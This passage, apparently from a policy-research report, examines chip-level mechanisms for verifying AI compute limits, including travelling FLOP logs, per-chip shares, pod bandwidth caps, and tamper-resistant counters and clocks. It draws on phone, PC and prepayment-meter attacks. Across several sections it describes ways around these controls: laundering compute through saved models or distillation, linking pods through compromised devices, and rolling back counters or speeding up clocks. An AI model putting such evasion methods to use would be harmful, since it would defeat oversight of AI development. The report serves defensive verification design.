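The total behind the chip's data is the sum of L(s) over all sessions. Keeping the higher of two counts for a session is correct because the count only rises, so the higher one already includes the work in the lower. A late or duplicate log therefore does no harm.

Petrie and Aarne give an example with two chips. Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The table compares their log with a simpler scheme in which each chip keeps one running total and adds any total it receives.

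| Event | Log on the chip concerned | Single running total |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's data | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's data | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The log gives the true total of 3,000. The single total is 5,000 because it counts A's work twice, and this error grows quickly. If the chips kept passing data back and forth without doing any more work, the single total would be nearly 29 million after 20 exchanges, and chips in a training run exchange data every few seconds.

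Keeping only the larger of the two single totals could instead undercount the work. If two chips each did 2,000 operations independently and then combined their results, the larger total would be 2,000, half the real amount. The interlock needs a separate entry for each session to avoid both errors.

To enforce a limit, the interlock also has to check the total before it accepts data. Suppose the limit is 10,000 operations and two chips have each done 6,000 on their own. Both comply, but combining their results would bring the total to 12,000. The interlock can prevent the violation by refusing the incoming data, so a monitor can enforce this rule.

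If a chip keeps computing while it sends a long message, later parts of the message may depend on work that the log at the front didn't include. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock add a reserve to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip uses up the reserve. Because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts together, the error from the reserve stays fixed.

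### How much each chip has to store

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually send each other. A log that size would burden short messages, and they suggest that chips between groups could summarise each group's counts.

The log is small because it keeps only the data needed to apply a FLOP limit. A full record of operations would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip starts about ten small programs a second and that describing each takes a kilobyte, for a total of 10 kilobytes a second per chip. For 100,000 chips working on one job, the record would grow by 1 gigabyte a second, or nearly 8 million gigabytes over 90 days. Such a record could be used to answer many more questions, such as what kind of model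 the chips were training, but no single chip could hold it.

The drawback is that every chip has to trust the logs it receives. An attacker who controls one interlock can make it accept a nearly finished model and send the model on with an empty log. Petrie and Aarne also note that one compromised device could impersonate others, because each sender shares a single encryption key with all its receivers. Occasional signatures with a key that the sender never shares would limit this impersonation, but they would add code to inspect.

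### Restarting at zero

Cutting power to reset the count to zero is an attack on a single-chip budget, but here it is the normal way to begin a job. The count describes the data on the chip, and the power cut erases that data too.

A chip's count and the model it holds must be erased together. If a chip held a half-trained model that had already used 10²⁶ FLOP and only the count went back to zero, the owner could continue training as if the model were new. The interlock must also choose a new session number each time the chip restarts. Suppose a chip did 2,000 operations, restarted from zero with its old session number, and did 1,500 more. Other chips would compare 1,500 with the 2,000 in their logs, keep the 2,000, and never count the new work.

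Owners have their own reason to restart their chips, because the log includes all work that could have affected the data, whether or not it did. If a chip is used to answer users' questions for a month and then joins a training run without a restart, the whole month's operations count toward the run's total.

### Work carried in from outside

A copy of the model saved to disk survives when the chip's memory is erased. The owner can load that copy into a new session as if it were ordinary training data, so the computation already used to train it is left out of the count. Petrie and Aarne call this danger FLOP "laundering". If the data left the chip with a signed certificate containing its log, the next session can add that log to its own, but this does not work for data that arrives without a certificate.

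One remedy is to audit the incoming data. The interlock computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes, and records it in the log. An auditor later inspects data with the same hash and confirms that people produced it, perhaps by checking random samples and their sources. An auditor should easily recognise a saved model, which is mostly a long list of numbers, but would find text written by another AI model much harder to identify.

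The alternative is a delay, where data may enter without an explanation if someone can show that it existed some months earlier. An auditor could attest to having seen the data's hash by then, or the owner could have published the hash on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. The owner can't register the hash before the data is finished because the hash depends on the finished data.

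Petrie and Aarne suggest three months for a system that stops each job at 10²⁶ FLOP. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But the first of the ten runs is not a restart, so there are nine gaps, which add up to 27 months. The time spent computing comes on top:

| Cluster, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip | Computing, ten runs | Waiting, nine gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
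| 10,000 chips | 38 months | 27 months | 65 months |
| 100,000 chips | 4 months | 27 months | 31 months |
| 1,000,000 chips | under 2 weeks | 27 months | just over 27 months |

Their figure of 30 months is therefore about right for a cluster of 100,000 chips but too high as a minimum. The delay matters most for the largest clusters, which would otherwise finish in weeks. It also limits only how fast one model can grow, since an owner could use the gaps to train other models and lose hardly any computing time. As with a speed cap, an owner who waits long enough can still exceed any total.

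Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from secretly working on one model at the same time. That holds for ordinary training, where chips wait for each other at every step, but it looks doubtful for newer methods whose chips exchange results only every few minutes.

They would also let small amounts of unexplained data enter immediately, as long as the log records how much. The allowance is difficult to set for chips that serve the public, because one large enough for a busy service would eventually let a whole model through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites preliminary research suggesting that a developer could compress a model to about one bit per parameter (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would then take up about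 50 gigabytes. By the paper's estimate of inference traffic, 128 chips reading users' text at full speed take in that much data in about a week.

### What the count misses

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log leaves out work whose results a chip never sends. Suppose 1,000 chips each try to solve a hard problem to produce training data, and only the ten that succeed send their answers. The log then includes only 1 per cent of the developer's computation. An authority could require every chip to send its log even when it has no result, but the total would then include unrelated jobs on the same network.

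A developer could also train ten specialist networks separately, each just below the limit. If someone later loaded all ten onto one chip with an interlock, the combined log would show nearly ten times the limit, and the chip could refuse them. The chip could not refuse them if the specialists ran in separate places and exchanged short text messages, which look like any other small outside input.

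The total also omits further training on chips without an interlock, since they will not update the certificate after the model leaves the guarded chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest preventing this by letting a model leave a device only in encrypted form, which only chosen devices with guarantee processors could decrypt. This would suit a company that wants to protect its models from theft, but not one that publishes them.

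Distillation uses one model's answers as training data for another. If the answers arrive with a certificate, the new model inherits the old model's entire count, even if it learned from only a few pages. But if a developer collects them as plain text from a public service, they carry no count. Ansari lists distillation, later tuning and distributed training as ways around today's compute thresholds. The travelling log would deal well with distributed training on chips that carry it, but only partly with the other two.

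### Fixed shares of the budget

A regulator could avoid the log by dividing the budget among the chips. If N chips each get a share b, their combined work cannot exceed N × b, regardless of how they communicate. Each chip needs only the single-chip counter or balance described earlier, which counts all of the chip's work, including failed attempts and work on separate modules.

For the same reason, shares are very restrictive. With a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP and 10,000 chips, each share is 10²² FLOP, which an H100 at full speed uses up in 116 days. After that, the chip can't run even the finished model. The scheme must also prevent the owner from combining these chips with others that have their own shares. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If shares had to guarantee that no combination of them could put 10²⁶ FLOP into one model, each chip could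 run at H100 speed for about 83 minutes in its lifetime.

Shares therefore work only if an authority allocates them to each project and knows who owns which chips. But they have an advantage over rules about networks when training is decentralised, because a chip's balance falls at the same rate whether its partners are in the same rack or on another continent. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size the most, and to affect licensing less. An attacker who breaks into one chip also gains only that chip's work, whereas one compromised interlock could hide the work of thousands of chips.

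### Limits on which chips may be linked

The other substitute limits communication between chips instead of counting operations. RAND's "fixed set", as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, joins a group of chips into a pod at assembly. Chips in the pod can exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. The rule is a stateless cap because each chip checks a partner's identity against a list and current traffic against a limit. An adjustable version would let a regulator change the number of chips that may connect.

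The identity check needs encryption, so that only approved chips can read what a chip sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power. A fixed set of chips would also shrink whenever one had to be replaced. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on its 16,384 chips, according to Rahman, and at that rate a pod of 128 chips would have about 22 a year. O'Gara and colleagues therefore list a secure way of admitting replacements as an open problem.

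Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow the outside link would have to be. They propose special network equipment, watched by cameras and inspectors, instead of new chips. Their example uses pods of 128 H100s and the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each pod trains its own copy of the model on different data and exchanges about 810 gigabytes of corrections with the others every 6.2 seconds. A pod that only answers questions needs to pass text in and out.

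| Use of the link | Traffic in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes a second |
| Training with exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller | 13.1 megabytes a second |
| Proposed cap | 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) |
| Answering questions | 85 kilobytes a second |

The cap allows inference but would slow even the economical kind of training about a hundredfold. Dividing the model's layers among the pods would not help the developer much either. Scher and Thiergart calculate that such a system could process about 1,250 fragments of text a second after generous compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

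But loading the model through the same link would take 75 days. They would therefore allow periodic bursts at full speed, for instance once every 48 hours. This exception makes the cap stateful, since the equipment must record the time of the last burst. It probably doesn't open a serious loophole, because pods that exchanged corrections only in these bursts would train alone for almost 28,000 steps at a time, while the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500.

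### What low-communication training does to the link limit

The margin in the second row of the table has clearly narrowed since 2024. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that new methods often make exchanges between copies up to 500 times less intensive. Rahman describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, whose developers trained it over the internet and compressed its corrections by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. If the two savings multiplied, training a model like Llama would need about 1.8 megabytes a second, and the proposed cap would slow it by a factor of 14 instead of 100. Savings rarely multiply so neatly, though, and results with very infrequent exchanges come mainly from small models.

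Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using small clusters connected by ordinary broadband, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. Most of this is extrapolation, because the largest published run of this kind as of May 2026, Covenant-72B, used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

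The same simulation gives some support to strict link limits. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, cutting each cluster's connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raised the cost about ninetyfold. Scher and Thiergart's cap is a tenth of that lower speed, although their pods are larger and so put more computing power behind each link. Rahman rejects bandwidth caps on internet connections because a developer can easily get a faster line and no regulator can check every household. A limit inside the chip or its network equipment would not have that weakness, and Rahman expects the fixed set to block this kind of training directly.

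The cap would still have to withstand tampering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could link pods by carrying only the averaged corrections between them. An owner could also hide a radio transmitter in a pod, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals. They also expect the cap to need revision as training methods change. If developers start using most of their computing to generate training data, the pods will be doing inference, which the cap deliberately allows.

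Chips already in use are a problem for the fixed set. Rahman notes that no current chip has the mechanism and that it can be added later only to chips that already have certain firmware. Recent training methods can also combine different types of chip in one run, so a developer could add old, unrestricted chips to new ones. Scher and Thiergart's network equipment could be fitted to existing chips, but it works only in data centres that admit inspectors. They estimate it would take less than two years to develop.

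## Experiments on resetting counters and clocks

Scher and Thiergart's network equipment has to store the time of its last burst, and every usage budget depends on a stored number. An owner who can restore that memory to an earlier state regains the usage the chip had already deducted. Researchers have no AI chip with a tamper-resistant meter to test this on, but phones and PCs have a similar counter. They count wrong passcode guesses to limit how many a person can make, and researchers have spent years trying to reset that count.

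### Extra guesses on an iPhone

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes an attack that resets the iPhone 5c's count of wrong passcodes. After five wrong passcodes, the phone imposes growing delays, from about five seconds up to an hour, and it can erase its data after ten. It stores the count in a flash memory chip separate from its main processor. Skorobogatov copied that chip and restored the copy after every six guesses, which allowed six more. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours, or 20 with cloned chips prepared in advance. The parts cost less than $100. Six months earlier, the director of the FBI, which had wanted to unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c, had told reporters that this method did not work.

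The iPhone 5c combines the passcode with a key built into its processor, so an attacker has to guess passcodes on the phone itself. This encryption did not prevent the attack, because the old copy was genuine data from the same phone and the processor had no other record to compare it with. A usage budget stored this way would be vulnerable to the same attack.

Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, part of its platform security guide, describes a later fix. In devices first released in autumn 2020 or later, a separate security chip holds the count in a "counter lockbox", along with a secret that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data. The processor reaches this chip over an encrypted and authenticated link. The chip raises the count before it checks the passcode, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power between the two steps. If the count passes its maximum, the chip erases the lockbox.

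Some older devices have a memory chip with no security features of its own, which relies on a private connection to the secure processor. Apple's guide is a manufacturer's description and reports no attempts to break the new design.

An AI chip could store its record of used licences in a similar component, but the lockbox counter has only 8 bits and returns to zero after each correct passcode. A budget counter must be much larger, and the chip's owner must have no legitimate way to reset it.

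### The same weakness in PCs

Windows 11 also accepts four-digit PINs. It relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that protects keys and counts wrong guesses. In most modern PCs, the TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of the main processor and stores its encrypted records on a separate flash chip on the circuit board. Some newer PCs use flash chips with a built-in counter that should only rise, which lets the processor recognise an old record.

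*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) is the first practical security analysis of these counters in PCs. The researchers placed a small device on the wires between processor and flash chip, and found two independent ways around the protection. AMD's processors send a command to increase the counter but never check that it increased, so the device can block the command. Flash chips from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market for this type of memory, leak the counter's secret key when an attacker disturbs their power supply, and the attacker can then forge the counter's responses. Two AMD desktops without such a flash chip accepted an old copy of the memory without any further attack, while all the Intel systems withstood that simple test.

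With the AMD flaw, finding a four-digit Windows PIN would take at most 40 hours instead of 69 days. With the Winbond flaw, finding a six-digit PIN that protects an encrypted disk would take at most 20 days instead of 19 years. Werling and colleagues extrapolated these times from two demonstrations, trying 236 PINs in each before reaching the right one. Ten years earlier, Skorobogatov needed about 40 hours for a phone.

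AMD could repair its flaw with new firmware, as long as fuses or something similar prevented anyone from going back to the old version. Winbond would have to change its hardware. As of November 2026 neither company had committed to a fix, and Microsoft had promised only to recommend PINs of at least six digits.

The two flaws call for different kinds of inspection. A rival state could have noticed AMD's missing check by reading the firmware. Finding the Winbond leak required attacking the chip, because neither the code nor the documentation would have revealed it. Winbond's datasheets repeat, almost word for word, the industry standard's requirement for resistance to power disturbances. A treaty body would need to attack samples of its own hardware in the same way, preferably before thousands of chips were in use.

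Tying a counter to one processor also makes repairs harder. When the flash chip in one test laptop failed, Werling and colleagues could not replace it, because the processor would accept only the original chip's key. The laptop's maker offered to replace the whole main board. Large AI clusters have hardware failures every day, so a treaty would need a secure way to transfer or cancel a broken chip's balance.

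### How often a chip can save its count

Protected memory can also be slow, and it wears out. Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011), in *Memoir*, measured write times of 34 to 82 milliseconds for the permanent memory of TPMs and expected the memory to survive only about 100,000 writes. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, tested the counters that Intel provided for SGX, a processor feature that runs a program in a protected area that the operating system cannot read or change. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes.

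The table applies these two lifetimes to an H100 that saves its usage count at regular intervals. The last column gives the most work the chip could do between two saves.

| Interval between saves | Life with 100,000 writes | Life with 1.05 million writes | Work between saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 hours | 12 days | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 1 minute | 69 days | 2 years | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 1 hour | 11 years | 120 years | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

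Slow writes and wear hardly matter for a FLOP budget, though they are a serious problem for a bank or a database, which may have to save its state many times a second. Even the weaker memory would last 11 years with the hourly saves that O'Gara and colleagues suggest.

More worryingly, reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery that powers a PC's settings memory, deleted all the SGX counters. An AI chip would have to stop if its counter were missing, as in Petrie's designs, where a power cut leaves the balance empty and the chip stops. It would also have to stop if the counter's memory wore out, because an owner could wear it out on purpose.

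Crashes create another difficulty. If a device raises its protected counter and then loses power before it saves the matching record, no record will ever match the counter again, and the device refuses to work. If it saves the record first, an attacker can interrupt it before the counter rises and start again from the older record.

Parno and colleagues solved this by keeping a short fingerprint of all past inputs in the protected memory. After a crash, the device may repeat its last step, but only with the same input. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a step. A usage meter is simple enough to work this way. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) offers another minimal method for the same problem, suitable for SGX processors.

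A second version of Memoir writes to protected memory only twice each time the computer starts, and Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would then last more than 136 years. But this version needs a backup power supply to survive a sudden power failure. Under a treaty, the chip's owner controls the power, so the backup would have to sit inside the tamper-proof enclosure. A computer checked the 5,816-step proof of Memoir's safety, but the proof assumes that nobody mounts a sophisticated attack on the hardware, which a treaty could not assume.

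### Other machines as witnesses

Secure processors still do not guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state, according to *Chimera* (2026), a study of secure voting among computers. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) reports that commercial secure processors rarely offer counters that can only rise.

Matetic and colleagues therefore had machines store each other's counters. Each time a protected program changes its state, it sends a new count to a group of other secure processors. After a restart, it retrieves the latest count from them and rejects any record with an older count. An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, much less time than updating Intel's own counter.

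The size of the group depends on how many machines may fail. Let n be the number of machines, f the number that an attacker may control, and u the number that may be out of reach at any time. The program stores each new count on at least n − u machines, and after a restart it asks at least n − u. These two sets have at least n − 2u machines in common. If that overlap is larger than f, at least one honest machine in it holds the newest count. The group therefore needs:

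n ≥ f + 2u + 1

The witnesses would have to belong to several states, because a state that owned the whole group could reset every machine to its initial state and defeat the scheme. Suppose each state supplies k machines, and the scheme must still work when one state cheats and another is offline. Then f and u both equal k, and the group needs 3k + 1 machines. Three states supply only 3k, so the scheme needs at least four. Messages between continents take longer, but a chip that saves its count once an hour could easily tolerate the delay. The bigger obstacle is that the data centre needs a permanent outside connection, which many operators of sensitive facilities would refuse.

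Detecting a rollback afterwards may be enough. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a way for users of a protected database to compare what they have received and notice if it has returned to an older state. The database kept 72 to 98 per cent of the performance it had without this check. A licensing authority could similarly store each chip's last reported total and treat a lower total in the next report as evidence of rollback. This works without a permanent connection, but only for chips that report.

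Counters also fail if two copies of a program run at once. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposed systems and found roughly 20 per cent insecure against cloning, including some whose counters protect them from rollback. Two copies of a usage meter could each use up the same balance. A guarantee processor can avoid this more easily than a general-purpose computer, because it needs to run only one meter and need not let the owner start another.

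### Clocks that run fast or slow

Intel deprecated SGX's trusted-time function in 2020. A program in the protected area can still read one of the processor's timers, but the operating system can suspend the program for any length of time and change the timer's value in the meantime. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposed that secure processors work in groups of three. After an interruption, each processor requests the time from the other two and queries an outside time server only if neither can supply it.

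Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, built a version of Triad and attacked one member of the group. They delayed some of its encrypted messages by a tenth of a second while it was measuring its clock's speed against the time server, without reading or forging any. Depending on which messages they delayed, the clock ran about 9 per cent slow or 11 per cent fast. The fast clock also pulled the two honest members' clocks forward, because every member adopts the latest time it receives, a rule the designers had chosen to keep clocks from going backwards.

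Whether an owner wants a fast or a slow clock depends on the rule. A clock that loses 9 per cent would stretch a 90-day permission to 99 days. A clock that gains 11 per cent would shorten a 30-day window to 27 days, so the allowance would come back sooner. If one clock served both rules, an owner who sped it up to shorten the window would also bring the expiry date forward, which would discourage some cheating. A TPM's clock is not a safe substitute because its owner can configure it to drift by up to 32.5 per cent, so a 90-day permission could last 133 days.

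*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) presented a repair within months. Members use each other's clocks only to check their own, never to set them. They measure clock speed over a longer period of around 100 seconds, and must recheck the time at intervals even if nothing interrupts them. Ordinary drift falls to the usual standard for networked computers, which would add up to about two minutes in 90 days. The design works as long as attackers control fewer than half of the machines, but a single state may run all the machines in a national data centre.

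Newer secure processors from Intel and AMD protect whole virtual machines and guard the clock even against the software that manages those machines. However, the trusted code base is larger because it now includes an operating system.

A guarantee processor with its own clock and battery would avoid most of these attacks, which came through the operating system or the network. After a battery failure, the owner could still delay the signed message that resets the clock, but the chip could reject any message that arrived more than a minute after it was requested. The clock would then be at most a minute slow, a trivial error for a 90-day permission.

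### What an owner could gain under each rule

A stateless cap keeps no record of past use, so the owner gains nothing by restoring old memory while the cap stays the same. The owner can still attack the reading or the switch. A guarantee processor that ordered a chip to slow down but never checked its speed would repeat AMD's mistake. Readings are also vulnerable. Werling and colleagues were able to disturb the power supply and change the counter values that another maker's flash chips returned. If the parties later lower the cap, the chip has to store which ruleset is newest, because returning to the old ruleset would restore the old cap.

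A cumulative budget needs memory that cannot be rolled back, unless the chip requests a new licence after every power cut, as in Petrie's design with random nonces. Exemptions need the same protection if an authority can withdraw them or if they can be used only once. *Chimera* gives the example of a computer that votes, returns to an earlier state and votes again. An owner could reuse a one-time emergency exemption in the same way.

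An expiry date depends on a trustworthy clock. It also depends on protected memory if the chip saves the current time somewhere the owner can restore an earlier value. A rolling-window limit is the most exposed of the five, because the owner can defeat it either by erasing recent use from the record or by running the clock fast until that use drops out of the window.

### From one laptop to 10,000 chips

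Skorobogatov and Werling's team attacked devices whose memory chips sit on an open circuit board. The proposed enclosure for AI chips would keep the connections to memory behind tamper sensors, so these experiments are weak evidence of how well it would resist attack. They show what can happen if a designer leaves part of the memory outside the enclosure.

A state would also have far more resources than these researchers did. Someone unlocking a particular phone must avoid breaking it, but the owner of 10,000 AI chips could destroy a hundred of them to learn how the enclosure works. The state would then need an attack it could repeat on the others. Suppose each chip saved a weekly balance of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in memory that the owner could restore. Gaining an extra 10²⁶ FLOP would take 17 restorations per chip, or 170,000 in total. At 90 seconds each, as on the iPhone, these would take 4,250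 hours, or about two years of work for one person. A government could easily afford that, and a flaw exploitable through software alone would take less labour.

A state cheating on a treaty would have to hide the extra computing for months from inspectors, who could compare the chips' usage reports with the data centre's electricity use. In this respect cheating is harder than unlocking a stolen phone, because a thief needs the right PIN only once and nobody checks the phone afterwards.

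## Lessons from deployed devices that enforce usage rules

No AI chip enforces a usage budget yet, but millions of cheaper devices have enforced similar rules for years, often in the homes of people who would gain by breaking the rules. Phones have limited how many times their owners could play a song. Prepayment meters cut off a household's electricity when its credit runs out. Tachographs in lorry cabs record how long each driver has been at the wheel.

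### A policy language for songs

The Open Mobile Alliance (OMA), an industry body with nearly 350 member companies in 2004, wrote a standard for selling songs, ringtones and games on phones. The seller encrypted each item and issued a separate licence containing the key and the conditions of use. A small trusted program on the phone enforced those conditions. Most phones had such a program by 2011, according to *Allocating User Requests to Licenses in the Open Mobile Alliance DRM System* (Triantafyllou, Stefaneas and Frangos, 2011).

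Sellers wrote the conditions in a rights language. Cover Pages (2004), a reference site for document standards, reproduced parts of a draft. Each permission, such as "play" or "print", could have one or more constraints.

| Constraint | What it allows | What the phone stores |
|---|---|---|
| Count | A number of plays | Plays left |
| Timed count | A number of plays, where a play counts only after a set time | Plays left, and a timer for the current play |
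| Accumulated | A total playing time | Time left |
| Interval | A period that starts with the first play | The time of the first play |
| Dates | Use between two fixed dates | Nothing about past use, but it needs a trusted clock |

Count, timed count and accumulated time constraints set cumulative budgets, while interval and date constraints create time-limited permissions. A right limited only by dates is stateless. The other four constraints make a right stateful, because the phone has to update a record when somebody uses it. Two further constraints tie a permission to a particular person or system. The language has no rolling-window limit.

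The interval would be a poor choice for AI chips because it would bring back the problem of saved-up licences. OMTP's *Mobile Content Security Requirements for OMA DRM V2 Enabled Terminals* (2008), a phone-industry document, requires the period to begin at the first use, not when the licence arrives. A customer could therefore buy a month of music in January and start it in June.

Counting plays also required defining a play. Under OMTP's requirements, resuming a song after a phone call, making a thumbnail, and checking how many plays remain do not use up a play, but playing a song while it downloads does. Each of these rules needs code, and the phone has to store the point where an interrupted song stopped. A budget in FLOP avoids most of this, because a job that stops halfway has used exactly the FLOP it performed before stopping.

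The draft standard sensibly requires a phone to refuse a whole permission if the phone does not recognise or cannot enforce one of its constraints. Under the same rule, an old AI chip that received a ruleset with a new kind of limit would stop instead of ignoring the limit. But the draft also allows unlimited use when a constraint is empty. In a treaty ruleset, a clerical error could then remove a limit, so an empty constraint should permit nothing.

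The draft also lets one licence inherit conditions from another, as when a subscription covers many songs, but only one level deep. Chip designers could copy this restriction, which allows shared conditions without requiring the checker to follow a long chain of documents.

### Backups and repeated licences

A customer might use up a licence for ten plays and then load the same licence again. To prevent this, phones kept lists of the stateful licences they had already accepted. According to its 2010 documentation, Symbian, Nokia's phone operating system, applied this protection to licences limited by count, timed count, interval or accumulated time. OMTP required phones to have room for at least 1,000 licences, but only 100 entries in each list of accepted ones. When a list is full, the phone has to refuse new stateful licences or delete an old entry, unless it can recognise old licences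 some other way.

Backups are a harder problem. Symbian's backups could include licences, protected by strong encryption. Encryption does not prevent rollback, as the iPhone 5c attack showed, so the phone must keep a record of used plays outside the backup. A licence with only an end date needs no such record. OMTP notes that stateful licences need attention in backups, and also requires that neither the user nor malicious software can turn back the phone's clock.

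### Which licence to use first

Suppose a customer has one licence to play song A or B once before the end of the month, and another to play song A or D ten times. When the customer plays A, the phone has to count the play against one of them. OMA's rules put unlimited rights first, then rights with dates, then intervals, then timed counts, then counts. The phone therefore uses the dated licence, and the customer can no longer play B. If it had used the other licence, the customer could still have played B once and A or D nine times. Triantafyllou and colleagues give this example and propose that the phone avoid using up a licence that covers several songs or, if some loss is inevitable, ask the customer.

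The problem has no perfect automatic solution. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a proof by Barth and Mitchell that, under OMA's rules, any method that assigns each use to a licence as it happens can leave a user with fewer options after receiving more generous licences. Checking whether a whole sequence of uses fits a set of licences is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

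The same choice would arise for AI chips if an owner held both an ordinary licence and one for exempt work. The simplest answer is to let the owner name a licence for each job. The chip then checks only whether that licence covers the work and has enough allowance left. A bad choice can waste the owner's allowance but cannot let the owner exceed what the authority granted, so the difficult search for the best licence can run on an untrusted computer.

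*Formal Specification and Verification of the OMA License Choice Algorithm* (Triantafyllou, Ouranos and colleagues, 2010) proved that any licence the phone chooses is valid at the time. This protects the seller, but the proof did not reveal the lost plays. The 2011 paper found that the same procedure could take rights away from customers. Rival states would need to prove both that a chip never allows too much and that it never refuses work its owner is entitled to do.

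### How a prepayment meter refuses a used token

Engineers in South Africa developed the Standard Transfer Specification (STS) in 1993, and it is now an international standard for prepaid electricity. A customer who buys electricity receives a token, a 20-digit code to type into the meter. The vending system encrypts the amount and an identifier into the code. The encryption makes it hard to guess a valid code, change the amount or use a stolen vending machine to produce tokens, as Infrastructure News explains.

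The identifier is a 24-bit number that gives the minutes since 1 January 1993, according to the STS Association, the industry body responsible for the standard. The meter works offline, roughly as follows:

1. It decrypts the code with its own key and refuses it if the result is not a valid token.
2. It compares the identifier with a list from recently used tokens. It refuses the new token if its identifier is on the list or is older than everything there.
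3. Otherwise it adds the identifier to the list, drops the oldest entry if the list is full, and adds the electricity to the balance.
4. It subtracts electricity as the household uses it, and cuts off the supply at zero.

Suppose the list has room for three identifiers and contains 500, 620 and 700. The customer enters a token with identifier 650, so the meter drops 500 and keeps 620, 650 and 700. If the customer then enters the token with identifier 500 again, the meter still rejects it, because 500 is older than 620, the oldest identifier left on the list. A list of fifty identifiers would take only 150 bytes.

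Petrie's firmware design for AI chips needs even less memory because it stores only the highest licence number so far. However, the owner has to load the licences in order, whereas the meter lets customers enter recent tokens in any order. Data centres load licences in bulk and can easily sort them first, so storing only the highest number seems the better choice for chips.

### The day the identifiers ran out

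A 24-bit field can count 16,777,216 minutes, or just under 32 years, so the identifiers ran out on 24 November 2024. The next identifier would have been zero, and the meters would have rejected every new token as an old one. Households would have lost electricity once their credit ran out, as Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover* describes.

To fix this, utilities had to clear each meter's list and also change its key so that it could no longer decrypt old tokens. Otherwise, customers could have reused them. A technician or the customer had to go to each meter and type in special key-change tokens. The new identifiers count from 2014 and will run out in 2045, according to Engineering News' *Industry body pioneers awareness programme to upgrade vending systems*.

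The update affected 70 million meters worldwide. About 11 million were in South Africa, and the national utility Eskom was responsible for 6.6 million of those, according to *Eskom reports initial success in avoiding prepaid meter catastrophe* (Creamer Media, 2023). *Eskom prepaid customers reminded to recode their meters before November 24* (Parker, 2024) reports that the figure for Eskom's areas was 6.9 million by October 2024 and that Eskom ruled out any extension. To finish on time, Eskom needed to update about 15,000 meters a day for 15 months. The small municipality of Midvaal took a year to update its 16,756 meters, according to *Midvaal says all electricity prepaid meters in its areas of supply* (Burger, 2024).

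There seems to be no official final count of the meters that missed the deadline. Token sales alone would be hard to count from, since when a household stops buying tokens, its meter may have been rejected, the house may be empty, or it may have an illegal connection. A treaty body that relied on licence requests would have the same difficulty with chips that stopped requesting them.

The immediate mistake is easy to avoid on a chip. Eight more bits would have made the field last over 8,000 years, but meter designers had to fit everything into a code short enough to type. Licence files don't have to be typed, so they can hold a longer field. Updating chips would also take less travel, since a single large AI cluster can contain as many chips as Midvaal has meters.

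A chip's record of used licences is hard to reset safely, because anyone who can clear it without changing the key can make every spent licence valid again. The reset procedure therefore belongs in the trusted code base, even if nobody expects to use it for decades. Changing the key could make a chip with a full record usable again if the record is erasable, but not if it is stored in fuses, which can't be restored once blown.

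### Theft around the meter

South Africa also provides evidence of how people get around a budget when the device itself refuses used tokens. *Eskom's R30bn profit can't outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026) reports that electricity theft, tampering, illegal tokens and a hacked vending system cost Eskom R6.6 billion (6.6 billion rand) in its 2026 financial year. *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement* (McLeod, 2026) reports that 13.1 terawatt-hours were lost to theft, worth R29 billion in unbilled revenue. If both figures refer to the same electricity, the first works out to about R0.50 per kilowatt-hour and the second to about R2.20. The first may be closer to the cost of producing the electricity and the second to the price customers pay. Neither total separates illegal tokens from illegal connections, so they do not measure how well the tokens work.

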